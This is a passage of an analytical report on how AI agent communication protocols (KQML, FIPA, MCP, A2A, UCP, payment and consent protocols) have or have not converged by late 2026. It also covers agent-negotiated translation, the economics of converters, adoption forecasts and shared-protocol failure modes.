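Labrou and colleagues, who had helped to develop KQML, thought that formal meaning mattered much less in practice than the debate suggested. Different KQML implementations generally couldn't work together, mainly because a research group gained nothing by making its agents talk to another group's. There was also no running service where a developer could register an agent by sending a message, so each project built its own directory and naming system.

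FIPA gave its agent communication language, ACL, the official specification that KQML lacked, but this did not bring it users. In the spring of 1998, Labrou and colleagues knew of no published, deployed system that used FIPA ACL. FIPA had 56 members in 2002, and even they had no obligation to adopt its standards.

Telecom Italia and the University of Parma developed JADE, a free framework for building FIPA agents, and the EU helped fund Agentcities, a worldwide test network. By the end of the Agentcities project, more than 160 agent containers (the programs in which agents run) had registered, using more than ten different platforms. But Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) report in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* that agents that followed the standard needed agreements outside it before they could work together. One likely reason is that a message could name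 an ontology to define its vocabulary, but somebody had to write that ontology and persuade everyone else to use it. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) also criticizes FIPA for identifying the problem of shared meaning without solving it.

Agentcities also shows how a shared specification can turn into shared code. More than 75% of the active platforms used JADE, and developers often judged a program's compliance with FIPA by whether it worked with JADE, so a mistake in JADE could have become part of the standard in practice.

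Meanwhile, programmers were building web services that mostly handled each request separately, whereas FIPA agents held long conversations and had to keep track of each one. Programmers wrote gateways between FIPA agents and SOAP services, but Petrova and colleagues think these hid the mismatch without removing it. *Applications of Multi-Agent Systems*, a workshop report from the late 1990s, had warned that the field might have less than five years before other methods became de facto standards. That estimate was about right, and in 2005 FIPA gave up its independence and became a committee of the IEEE Computer Society.

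JADE did have serious uses, including a telecom management system that served millions of people a day. But a company that runs all the agents in a system can make them compatible without an open standard.

Petrova and colleagues argue that the main obstacle was that agents weren't capable enough for companies to want to connect them. This explanation seems the most convincing because it covers the failure of both KQML, which had users but no official body, and FIPA ACL, which had the reverse. It also makes the precedent less discouraging for today's protocols, because language models can do useful work and can usually work out what "deliver flour" means from a one-sentence description. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) nonetheless likens a recent protocol effort to FIPA's failed one, and points out that a model can respond differently to the same prompt, which makes agents less predictable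 than FIPA's formal system was meant to be.

### Which conditions seem to matter

TCP/IP benefited greatly from having working code before its specification was finished. FIPA wrote its specifications first and needed JADE partly to check them for contradictions. But KQML, SOAP and XMPP also had working code, so it seems to be more an entry requirement than an advantage.

The interests of the company with the most users explain more of the results. AOL prevented openness because it would have lost from it. JVC, the challenger, gained by licensing widely. Google connected its messaging service to others when it was new to the market, then stopped eight years later. A company's support for an open standard is therefore weak evidence of what it will do once it has most of the users.

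A standard also needs existing demand. Laboratories wanted to connect their computers and families wanted to watch films, whichever standard won. In 1998, almost nobody had an agent that needed to communicate with agents belonging to strangers. MCP started well on all these points because Anthropic released it with working libraries, had no dominant network to protect, and addressed a problem developers were already paying to solve.

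Shapiro and Varian's framework describes the contests over video, network and web-service standards well. It is less useful for messaging, where the dispute was over whether to connect at all, or for the agent languages, which had no real market to dominate. It also leaves out the regulator that ended the contest over chargers.

### How far the analogy can be trusted

People remember the standards contests that were long, expensive or embarrassing, but Varian's examples from 1998 include several that few people remember now. Two groups of companies sold incompatible 56K modems, then agreed on a joint standard within about a year. American mobile phone companies used three incompatible digital systems, with about 5 million, 2.5 million and 1 million customers, but the networks were connected, so people could still call each other. AM stereo radio stalled because car manufacturers invested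 in it and radio stations didn't. Systems can also become compatible without an open contest, and when that happens smoothly, there is no standards war to write about. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes three other ways to reach compatibility: negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or supporting several systems at once.

The lessons also depend on the choice of cases. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) covers nanomaterials, European environmental data, telecommunications and the architecture of the internet. Only the internet appears in both sets of cases. The paper's lessons concern adaptive governance, early agreement on definitions, ways to verify compliance, and collaboration between engineers and regulators.

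Three of the six contests here ended with one standard, if USB-C counts. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 88%, and these six weren't chosen at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. Unlike video recorders, agents can be updated overnight and given a second protocol without their owners buying a second machine. These cases also mostly show how a standard wins. Email, internet routing and the slow move to IPv6 are better guides to how hard it is to repair a standard afterward.

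## How far have agent protocols converged by December 2026?

Companies have converged on MCP for connecting agents to tools. A2A has by far the broadest support for delegating work to other agents, though its backers have published little about how much it is used. Google's UCP leads in shopping, mostly because Shopify enabled it for its merchants. Companies have not yet settled on protocols for payment, discovery or customer consent.

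| Layer | Main protocols | Latest position | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | MCP | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support it | Yes |
| Agent to agent | A2A | Version 1.0 in March 2026; joined the AAIF in August | Largely, on paper |
| Shopping | UCP; Agentic Commerce Protocol | UCP on by default in Shopify stores since June; its rival narrowed in March | Partly |
| Payment | AP2; x402; Machine Payments Protocol | Protocols with different jobs; no open standard for card credentials as of August | No |
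| Discovery | Agentic Resource Discovery; AGNTCY; Agent Network Protocol | The first of these launched only in summer 2026 | No |
| Identity and consent | Web Bot Auth; Trusted Agent Protocol; Personal Agent Protocol; PACT | First draft of the Personal Agent Protocol in October, with PACT feeding into it | No |

### Tools and delegation

Anthropic's largest competitors now build on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created. Apps inside ChatGPT run on MCP, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026). When a new version of MCP was released in July, Google Cloud promised to use it across its developer tools, and Microsoft credited MCP with taking its Foundry platform from dozens of integrations to thousands. Amazon wrote one of the first official extensions, for long-running tasks, so it probably expects to use MCP for a while.

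Many companies still have no MCP server, however, even among those that already offer interfaces to programmers. *E-Commerce Scores Like the Market* (2026) reports a November count from APIs.io, a directory of these interfaces. It found an MCP server at 22.8% of e-commerce providers and 16.4% of the rest. Where there is no server, an agent can often use the company's ordinary programming interface instead, or click through its website as a person would.

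Developers designed WebMCP for those websites. Like MCP, it gives agents tools, but the web page itself provides them to an agent in the browser. The agent can then call a function such as "add to cart" instead of guessing which button to press. OpenAI added WebMCP to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app in August, according to the start-up nekuda's *ChatGPT Now Supports WebMCP* (2026). A month later, Shopify extended its WebMCP tools to checkout, where an agent can place the order once the buyer confirms it, according to Southern's *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (2026).

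Version 1.0 of the agent-to-agent protocol A2A, its first stable specification, came out seven months after A2A merged with IBM's protocol. It lets agents negotiate which version of A2A to use. The cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon can all run A2A agents. The AAIF, which now hosts both A2A and MCP, has grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250, with Anthropic and OpenAI among its main backers, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*.

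This agreement about the specification doesn't show that agents delegate much work through it. Shopping provides one direct comparison, because UCP lets each shop choose whether agents reach it over MCP, A2A or another route. In May 2026, UCP Checker's *The State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) covered 5,294 shops with working UCP profiles. Of these, 5,258 offered MCP and two offered A2A. Those two weren't ordinary shops, since one dealt in identities for agents and the other sold audits to them.

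The comparison is a little unfair to A2A because Shopify chose MCP for nearly all of those shops at once, and buying something from a shop rarely requires a second agent. A2A may be more common inside large companies. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that supply-chain and financial companies use it in production, but doesn't say how much.

### Does China use the same protocols?

Huawei is the best evidence that Chinese and Western technology companies can adopt the same specification. US sanctions cut the company off from Google's apps, and its phones now run its own operating system, HarmonyOS. Yet Huawei has made A2A, a protocol designed at Google, the standard way for its assistant, Celia, to communicate with agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Celia can hand a long job to an app's agent, operate the app's screens through it, or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's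 WeChat is also using A2A to integrate with assistants from Huawei and Android phone makers, so that users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a video call.

The foundation published this account to promote A2A and included no usage figures. But the choice makes sense for Huawei, since A2A is free and Huawei can implement it without any American company's servers.

Payment is different. Alibaba launched its own Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol in January 2026 with companies that it mostly owns or backs. The next month, its affiliate Alipay announced that its AI Pay service had passed 120 million transactions, according to Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* (2026). Most were made through Alibaba's Qwen app, mainly for food and drink. In December 2025, Visa had announced "hundreds" of completed agent transactions in its pilots.

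The count covers AI Pay as a whole, so some of those purchases may not have used the new protocol. Even so, AI Pay is far ahead, and it is part of a system in which one corporate group supplies the assistant, the shop and the wallet. Such a group can make its agents work together without an open standard, as the telecom company that ran its own JADE agents did.

So far, Chinese and Western companies share a protocol for messages between agents but use separate ones for payment, where their banks and wallets already differed. The Chinese evidence comes from two large companies, which is too few to establish a national trend. Companies can also use the same protocol without connecting their services, as WhatsApp did for years with XMPP.

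### The contest over shopping

UCP's main rival is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe published in September 2025. IBM's old protocol and a protocol for coding tools are also called ACP (Branscombe, *The protocol proliferation problem*, 2026).

OpenAI first built ACP around Instant Checkout, which let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT. Forrester reports that Walmart found products sold this way converted at about a third the rate of products that linked to its website. OpenAI shut down Instant Checkout in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* says OpenAI also narrowed ACP to product discovery, leaving merchants to run their own checkouts.

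In April, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that steers UCP. Stripe had helped write ACP, which Microsoft's Copilot Checkout used. Rijo writes that Amazon was the biggest surprise because eight months earlier it had blocked the crawlers of several AI companies, including Google's. But joining the council commits a company to very little, and none of the five had yet rolled out UCP to stores. A German trade publication quoted by UCP Checker interpreted their participation as defensive.

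Many companies support both sides. Shopify's merchant dashboard covers shoppers who arrive from both ChatGPT and Google. A Shopify engineer chairs the AAIF's working group on agentic commerce, with a co-chair from OpenAI. Companies have little reason to choose between two protocols when supporting both takes little work, so this looks much less like a winner-take-all contest than the number of announcements suggests.

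An open protocol also doesn't guarantee access to the companies that use it. Google decides which merchants can sell through UCP in its own products. It announced in May that UCP would expand to Canada and Australia, but merchants there must wait until 2027 for the settings that selected American merchants can already use (Rijo, *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub*, 2026).

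### Are 26 shops using UCP, or millions?

Two counts of UCP adoption appeared nine days apart in May 2026. UCP Checker found 5,294 sites using it. Originality.ai, which makes AI-text detection software, found 26 in a scan of more than 3 million, according to PPC Land's *Only 26 sites have implemented UCP* (2026).

Both looked for UCP profiles, which businesses publish at a fixed web address. Originality.ai used PublicWWW, a search engine for the source code of web pages. This search probably finds pages that mention the profile's address and misses profiles that no page mentions. UCP Checker retrieves and validates the profiles themselves, so its count is better evidence of how many exist.

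But 5,241 of UCP Checker's 5,294 shops ran on Shopify, which had created their profiles for them. Counting Shopify as one business and adding the other 53 shops, 54 businesses had decided to adopt UCP, which is much closer to 26 than to 5,294. More had tried to adopt it. UCP Checker was tracking 642 custom-built sites that had attempted a profile, but only 45 of them had one that passed.

Growth rates can mislead in the same way. UCP Checker's total rose by 32% in a month, mainly because the company had improved its crawler, which found existing stores it had previously missed.

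Far more shops are now reachable. Shopify turned UCP on by default for every store in June, according to Lumar's *UCP profile* (2026). Shopify lets developers reach "millions" of merchants without applying (*Agentic commerce for every developer*, 2026). Most of those merchants have probably never made a decision about UCP, and they don't manage its versions. Shopify moved its stores to a new version over four days in April and has since added support for the August version.

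Large retailers are mostly missing from the public counts. Lumar, which tests websites, checked 12 sites in August and found four profiles, all on Shopify. Target, Walmart, Wayfair and Etsy had none, although all four had helped develop the protocol. Yet in May, Wayfair had become the first retailer to offer UCP checkout in Google's main search results, so it presumably has a private connection to Google. Google shoppers can benefit from that connection, but an unknown start-up's agent can't discover it. The open protocol was supposed to make such discovery possible.

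### Payment

Payment protocols are less fragmented than they appear, because several of them do different jobs. AP2 provides proof of what the buyer approved. If the restaurant's owner lets the agent spend up to $50 on flour, AP2 records that limit in a signed *open mandate*. Once the supplier quotes $30, a *closed mandate* ties the approval to that order.

Coinbase's x402 handles the payment itself. When an agent requests paid data, the server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". The agent pays in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, and the server releases the data. This suits purchases of a fraction of a cent, for which card fees would be too high. The restaurant could use x402 to buy a price report and AP2 to authorize the flour purchase. The closer rival to x402 is the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and the blockchain company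 Tempo launched in March 2026. It uses the same status code but also accepts cards.

Shops had hardly begun to use any of these in May. UCP Checker found one shop, a Dutch perfume seller, that supported AP2's mandates, and two services that accepted x402. But a survey of shops will miss most uses of x402, because its users are mainly programs buying data.

Card credentials are the most divided part. An agent needs a way to pay that doesn't reveal the card number. Stripe, Visa, Mastercard and American Express have each built their own, and in August the Agentic AI Foundation knew of no open standard that worked across networks.

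In November, OpenAI announced a wallet for agents, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept the wallet with their existing systems, as long as their websites don't block the agent and their fraud checks recognize the agent's purchases as legitimate. OpenAI is starting with ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. If the wallet works well, agents could buy from much of the web before most shops have adopted a shopping protocol.

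### Discovery and consent

An agent can fetch a company's A2A card or UCP profile if it knows the company's web address, but it first has to find the company. Agentic Resource Discovery, launched in the summer of 2026, is the newest attempt to standardize that step. People at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote it, with contributions from eight other companies, including Cisco. Cisco had already started AGNTCY, a Linux Foundation project for discovery and identity. The Agent Network Protocol is a third option.

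Branscombe suggests that so many companies want to write this standard because whoever controls how agents find services can influence which ones they find. David Mooter, a Forrester analyst, told her that the field was in a "land grab".

Companies also run their own directories. Claude's directory includes more than 950 MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Shopify maintains a catalog of its merchants' products that both ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot use. A mistake in that catalog could reach shoppers through two competing assistants, even though discovery has no common protocol.

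An online shop has to decide whether to let an agent in. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard led by Cloudflare, lets an agent sign its requests so the shop can verify who operates the agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on those signatures and also indicates whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay.

A signature doesn't show whether a customer allowed the agent to, say, cancel an order. On October 6, 2026, two pairs of companies announced protocols to address this. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, introduced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. It lets customers choose whether an agent can only read their account or can also make changes. Sierra's competitor Decagon and the start-up Instinct introduced the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT).

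Sierra and Meta published their first draft three days later. By October 11, PACT had become an input to their working group "rather than a rival, at least on paper", according to *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) from the independent tracker poppy.md. Neither side had an installed base to protect yet, which makes compromise much easier.

### What the adoption figures measure

The most impressive adoption figures are download counts, which are also the hardest to interpret. Anthropic reported in July that monthly downloads of MCP's SDKs had passed 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. A software project that is rebuilt 50 times a day and downloads the SDK each time would add 1,500 downloads a month. About 270,000 such projects would account for the entire figure, even if none of their agents ever called a tool.

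The fourfold growth in downloads is better evidence of adoption than the total, since repeated downloads inflate both the earlier and later counts. But it could still overstate adoption if downloads per project have risen. Coding agents now write and test a lot of software, and may trigger far more builds per project than programmers did a year ago.

Sales figures can also be a misleading measure of protocol use. UCP Checker reports that Shopify found orders from people referred by AI chatbots grew nearly 13-fold in a year. That shows rising demand for shopping with AI, but a person who clicks a link in a chatbot and buys on the shop's website hasn't used an agent protocol. The growth also started from a low base. In a study cited in Gillham's *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), Agentic Commerce Adoption*, unpaid visits from language models made up less than 0.2% of all visits to online shops.

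UCP Checker's shopping tests are more useful because they combine products from companies that had not prepared for each other. Agents based on 16 models attempted purchases at 105 shops in about 1,250 sessions, and reached checkout in 38% of them. Almost 99% of the shops in UCP Checker's directory had an A for conformance, so following the specification was not enough to ensure that agents could reach checkout.

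UCP Checker warns against treating the 38% as the success rate of real shoppers' agents, because developers use the sessions to look for faults. The rate also ranged from 0% to 52% across models, some of them already old, and current models would probably do better.

In about one session in ten, the agent chose a product variant that the shopping cart rejected, and kept trying until it ran out of turns. UCP Checker suspects a gap in the specification. A shop may sell a shirt in three sizes, each with its own identifier, but the April version of UCP didn't require the shop to specify which identifier belonged to which size, so even a fully compliant shop could leave the agent to guess. A smarter model might recover better from a wrong guess, but it can't deduce a size from an arbitrary code.

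### What companies keep closed

In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion published an open letter called Interoperable Context (2026). They promise to support standards that let people move their documents, instructions and skills from one agent to another, and they list MCP as one of the foundations. Anthropic and Google are not among the four.

The promise has an exception for chat histories, memories and personalization, which the companies write that users and platforms may reasonably expect to stay private within an agent or its platform. If the restaurant's owner wanted to switch assistants after two years, she could take her recipes and written instructions with her. But the letter doesn't commit anyone to letting her take what the old assistant might have learned, such as that she avoids a certain mill and needs Friday's flour by six in the morning. Without that information,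 she would have to teach the new assistant again, even if the two assistants shared many protocols.

Privacy is a good reason to keep those memories from other companies unless she asks to move them, but a poor reason to refuse her request. The letter doesn't distinguish between the two cases. It also describes context as including a person's habits and preferences, which are hard to separate from the memories and personalization it exempts.

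The motive may also be commercial, since in Katz and Shapiro's model the company with the most users tends to gain the least from compatibility. OpenAI said in November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, so of the four companies it may well have the most to lose if people could move their assistant's memories to a competitor.

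## Will convergence continue, or will agents translate between protocols?

The case for common protocols is that connections between systems are expensive for programmers to write and maintain. But a capable agent can read a shop's documentation and write the connection itself, or click through the website if there is no documentation. If this became cheap and reliable enough, companies could keep whatever formats they liked, and the increasing returns that push a market toward one standard would mostly disappear.

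Agents will probably translate between protocols a lot. But translation works much better for looking things up than for spending money, and agents that negotiate their own formats tend to end up sharing them.

### How Agora works

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) proposes Agora, a system in which agents write their own protocols as needed. The first demonstration has two agents, one for a company that runs guided tours of London and one for a weather service.

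The tour agent starts by asking for a forecast in ordinary English. The weather agent's language model reads the question, looks up the answer and replies in English. This works, but each exchange costs an average of $0.020 because both agents have to run a language model.

After a while, the tour agent checks whether the weather agent already supports a suitable protocol. It doesn't, so the two models negotiate one. They agree that a request will contain a location and a date, and that a reply will give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimeters and one of four weather conditions. They save this as a *protocol document*, a plain-text description complete enough for another agent to follow. Each model then writes a routine, a small program that handles its side of the exchange.

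From then on, the tour agent's requests include the document's *hash*, a short code computed from its text. Changing the text changes the hash, so no central body has to assign names or version numbers. If the weather agent has a routine for that hash, it runs the routine without using its model. An agent that doesn't recognize the hash can download the document from an address in the request, check that its text matches the hash, and have its model follow the instructions. If a routine fails, the agents go back to English.

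Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043, which the agents recovered by the third exchange. In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 queries to 15 services, such as restaurants and taxi companies. The total cost was $7.67, compared with $36.23 when the agents used only English.

Negotiation accounted for only 6% of the Agora network's costs, while 17% went on writing routines and 22% on checking whether an existing protocol was suitable. Most of the rest went on conversations in English. A well-known standard saves the checking, because everyone already knows which protocol to try first.

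The agents also shared their documents through three databases, and gradually came to use the same documents for the same tasks. So Agora shows convergence as well as translation. Reusing another agent's document takes less work than negotiating a new one, which is a form of increasing returns. All the agents also had to support Agora itself.

Few developers have taken this approach. Among the protocols classified in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), only Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) let agents develop new message formats while running. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) warns that negotiating before every exchange would be far too expensive, and leaves open how to reward agents for sharing the results.

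### The walled-gardens argument

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) argue more broadly that agents will make connecting any two digital services cheap and nearly impossible to prevent. Companies leave services unconnected partly because integration is expensive, and agents cut that cost. Companies with many users also benefit from staying closed, but they can't shut out agents that use the same screens as human customers. If people can take their data elsewhere or use several services at once, the company with the most users loses much of its advantage.

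The argument has become stronger as agents have improved. On WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks, the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. However, WebArena's sites are copies built for testing, and they don't block agents. Real companies can close accounts, demand proof that a visitor is human, or keep changing their systems, as AOL did to shut out Microsoft's messaging program. Cloudflare sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of useless pages.

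A shop has reason to be careful about blocking agents, since an agent in a customer's browser may be bringing it a sale. A social network that earns its money from advertising has less to lose by blocking them. Agents will therefore probably gain access to shops more easily than to social networks, which is unfortunate because social networks lock their users in more strongly.

Marro and Torr acknowledge that lock-in could move to the agents. If most people reach services through one assistant, its owner can bargain with those services or favor its commercial partners. They also want websites and agents to use signed permission documents that state what each agent may do and how often. Every website would have to be able to read those documents, so this remedy also needs a common standard.

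### What do newer tests show?

Translation is slow the first time. *SAGAI-MID* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) tested six language models on ten cases in which two systems used different data formats. The average translation took from about 9 seconds with the fastest model to more than 100 seconds with the slowest. Once a model had saved its translation as code, the code ran in under a millisecond.

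By comparison, in *The Cost of Saying Hello*, Varshney (2026) found that an A2A client could read another agent's card and be ready to send a task in 61 milliseconds, over a simulated connection with a 50-millisecond round trip. Standards also use tokens (the units in which companies bill for text). A model that reads the other side's list of capabilities uses 24 to 107 tokens on each, so a list of 200 can take up 11% of a 200,000-token memory. But the protocols are improving, and the 2026 version of MCP lets a client that has connected before skip the introductory messages.

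Agora was slower than fixed protocols in *ProtocolBench* (2025). Its average response times were 7.10 to 9.00 seconds, compared with 3.42 to 7.39 seconds for A2A. Both had success rates of about 60%.

Accuracy is a bigger concern than speed. In Larsen and Moghaddam's tests, the best setup produced exactly the right output 90% of the time. All six models perfectly handled simple cases, such as a change in capitalization. In the hardest cases, which involved converting units and renaming measurements, they averaged 50% to 56%. They nearly always filled in the right fields, and most mistakes were in the values.

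Mistakes like these are easy to miss. Suppose the restaurant's agent orders 50 kilograms of flour from a supplier that counts in 25-kilogram sacks. An adapter that copies the 50 into the quantity field orders 1,250 kilograms, and the order is still valid. Larsen and Moghaddam used models that are now fairly old, and current ones would probably do better, but even an excellent model can't reliably infer the unit if nobody wrote it down.

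*Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) tested whether two companies' agents could save money by agreeing on a shorter notation before they bargained over a purchase. In the main test, a small OpenAI model and a small Google model agreed on a notation in 121 of 135 dialogues but reached a deal in only 9. The models did even worse in plain English, with one deal in 118 dialogues, so the notation was probably not the main problem. Lee had also turned off the models' reasoning, and a third of the planned dialogues had no deal that both sides could accept.

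One side spent $0.000513 agreeing on the notation, which then saved it about $0.0000073 per turn. It would have needed 70 turns to break even, but conversations in English averaged 17.6. Under other assumptions about cached text, and for the other side, the break-even point was as low as 20 turns. With a different pair of models, one side's bill fell by a fifth and the other's didn't change, so the second side had little reason to agree to the notation.

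Agora saved much more because its routines replaced the model, whereas Lee's agents still needed a model to read every message. Agreed routines can handle a weather lookup without a model, but usually not a negotiation, so they suit frequent, predictable exchanges, which are also the easiest to standardize.

### What translation does not supply

Translation makes a message understandable, but it doesn't give the recipient a reason to trust it. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that communication protocols generally don't establish who built an agent, what it may do or who answers for its actions. The paper proposes a signed identity card that covers the agent's developer, code, operator and setting. It compares this design with more than 50 related efforts, so there is little sign of agreement yet.

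Digital signatures make translation harder. Suppose the restaurant's owner signs a payment mandate that lets her agent spend $50 on flour. The signature covers the exact contents of the mandate, so if an adapter rewrites it in another format, the signature no longer matches. The supplier then has to either understand the original format or trust whoever runs the adapter. It can trust a payment company, which has contracts with both sides and can cover losses, but it has no such assurance with an adapter that an agent wrote a few seconds ago.

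Liability is also easier to settle under a published standard. If the restaurant receives 50 sacks instead of 50 kilograms, both companies can look up how the standard defines the quantity field. If two models negotiated the format themselves, the companies may have to argue about the wording of a document that no person has read.

### Can converters make things worse?

An adapter between protocols is a cheap form of what economists call a converter. In *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (1992), Farrell and Saloner found that converters can make an inefficient market worse, because they reduce the harm from incompatibility and so give users less reason to agree on a standard.

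Suppose ten companies use protocol A, and each gains 1 for every other company it can reach. Five of them prefer A, which is worth an extra 5 to them. The other five would get an extra 5 from protocol B. The first group gets 9 + 5 = 14 each, and the second gets 9 each. A company that switched to B by itself could reach no others and would get only 5, so everyone stays with A.

Now someone offers a converter that costs 1 and preserves 60% of the value of each connection. A company that prefers B can switch to it, buy the converter and get 5 + 0.6 × 9 − 1 = 9.4, which is more than the 9 it gets by staying, so all five switch. Each of the ten companies then gets 4 from direct connections, 3 from the five connections through a converter and 5 from using its preferred protocol, minus 1 for the converter, for a total of 11. The companies that prefer B gain 2 each, and the others lose 3 each. If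 the companies hadn't known in advance which protocol would win, all ten would have expected to do better without the converter, since a single standard gives them an average of 11.5.

In this example, companies start to leave A once the converter preserves more than about 56% of a connection's value, but the group as a whole gains only if it preserves more than 70%. A free and perfect converter would give every company 14. So as AI gets better at translation, it could do some harm at first by splitting up users who would have shared a standard, and later become better than a shared standard.

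Converters may also arrive late. *The Provision of (Two-Way) Converters in the Transition Process* (Choi, 1995) models a new technology that replaces an old one. When the old technology's users buy the converters, they wait twice as long as would be best for everyone, because they ignore the benefit to the new technology's users. AI should reduce this problem by making converters cheaper.

Translation helps less when a company doesn't want to be compatible. Farrell and Saloner found that a firm that is the only supplier of a technology may want to make conversion costly. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Atari, which built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games. Nintendo blocked the converter with an encryption chip in each game and its legal rights over that chip.

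Other models give more favorable results. In *Compatibility and Proprietary Standards*, Liu, Gal-Or and colleagues (2008) found that an established firm and a new rival will agree to supply cheap converters unless network effects are very large. Both firms earn more because they compete less on price, and society sometimes gains too. This seems to fit shopping protocols reasonably well, as companies there already support both sides. It fits personal assistants less well if people become reluctant to leave the one that knows them best.

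### Forecasts to the end of 2029

Published forecasts are scarce and rather vague. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, expect that by 2030, MCP, A2A and a protocol from the company Fetch.ai will either have converged or be connected through a gateway. They give no probabilities, and their two outcomes cover almost every possibility except closed blocs. They also treat MCP and A2A as competitors, but the two do different jobs and can remain separate indefinitely.

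The probabilities below are the author's judgments, not the output of a model. "One dominant protocol" means one protocol accounts for at least three quarters of agent protocol use between companies in that layer. "Closed blocs" means most agents can't use services outside their company and its partners, even if the message formats match. The middle column covers everything else, including companies that support several protocols.

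| Layer | One dominant protocol | A few, linked by converters | Closed blocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Agent to agent | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Shopping | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Payment | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Discovery | 15% | 50% | 35% |
| Identity and consent | 25% | 50% | 25% |

**Tools.** Every major AI company supports MCP, and a rival protocol would have to offer developers something much better to make up for having fewer tools. The estimate should fall sharply if OpenAI or Google releases new products that don't support MCP.

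A2A has no comparable rival for communication between agents, but there is little public evidence that it is heavily used. The 55% estimate includes a 10% chance that MCP takes over this role, because companies may find it simpler to treat another company's agent as a tool. Published counts of tasks delegated between companies would be the most useful new evidence. If those counts are still very small in 2028, A2A's lead will be much weaker evidence of convergence.

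Supporting two shopping protocols costs companies little, so they have little reason to drop one. UCP would become the protocol most likely to dominate if Walmart, Target and Amazon opened public profiles to agents from any company. If they accepted only agents from selected partners, closed blocs would become more likely.

**Payment.** Banks, cards and wallets already differ between regions, and payment companies make money by connecting them. These companies can also take responsibility for a translation, which makes converters more practical here despite the problem with signatures. A single protocol would be more likely to dominate if Visa, Mastercard and American Express adopted a common credential for agents.

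**Discovery.** An agent can easily search several directories, so it doesn't need a single one. But a directory's owner can influence which businesses get customers, and so has a strong reason to keep control of it. Closed blocs should become less likely if a leading assistant starts using independent directories by default.

**Identity and consent.** The quick move in October to combine the two consent protocols was encouraging, and most companies can build on OAuth. But Dey and Viradecha describe the large cloud companies' identity systems for agents as proprietary. It would be a clear sign of progress if one of those companies accepted agents registered with another without making them register again.

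These outcomes are related, since a serious dispute between the largest companies could split several layers at once. But the chance that every layer has a single dominant protocol is at most 10%, the chance for payment alone.

MCP could also dominate its layer and still handle only a minority of what agents do. Most companies in APIs.io's November count had an ordinary programming interface but no MCP server, and agents are getting better at using such interfaces directly. The author estimates a 55% chance that in 2029 agents will use tools more often through ordinary interfaces and websites than through MCP. Few companies publish figures that would settle this, but cloud providers could measure it from their own traffic.

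## How can a shared protocol make many agents fail together?

If the forecasts above are roughly right, most agents will connect to tools through one protocol by the end of 2029. A fault could then reach many of them in four ways. It could be in the specification, in an implementation that many companies use, or in a service that many depend on. It could also start in one company's agent and spread to others through the connections that the shared protocol creates.

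The town whose ten bakeries have agents that order flour overnight can illustrate all four.

| Where the fault lies | What might happen | Would a bakery with its own implementation escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rules leave out the unit of quantity, so sacks and kilograms get confused | No, if it follows the rules |
| Common implementation | An SDK can't process the last day of February | Often, but not always |
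| Common service | The directory of mills goes offline, or lists a thief's address | No, if it uses the same directory |
| Connections | One mill's agent breaks down, and its customers overload the other mills | No |

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the cause of a joint failure into two parts. The *root cause* is the original mistake or event, such as a bug. The *coupling factor* is whatever makes several systems susceptible to it, and their examples include using the same software, maintenance staff or interface. A shared protocol is a coupling factor, so it does no damage until there is also a root cause.

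UCP Checker suspected a gap in UCP over which identifier belonged to which shirt size. That would be a fault in the specification, so every compliant implementation could have had it, and writing more implementations wouldn't have helped.

Corrupted data in a shared service can be worse than an outage. If the directory of mills goes offline, the agents get an error and can try another directory, but if someone alters an entry, the agents get an address that looks normal and may send money to it.

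Agents that share a weakness may still fail at different times. A bug that appears only in orders above 999 sacks will stop the bakeries on different nights, if at all, whereas a bug that depends on the date will stop them all on the same night. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy kept the system going through 82% of software failures, because it was rarely in the same state as the first. That protection is much weaker against an attacker, who can send all ten bakeries an oversized order on the same night.

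### Failures that spread

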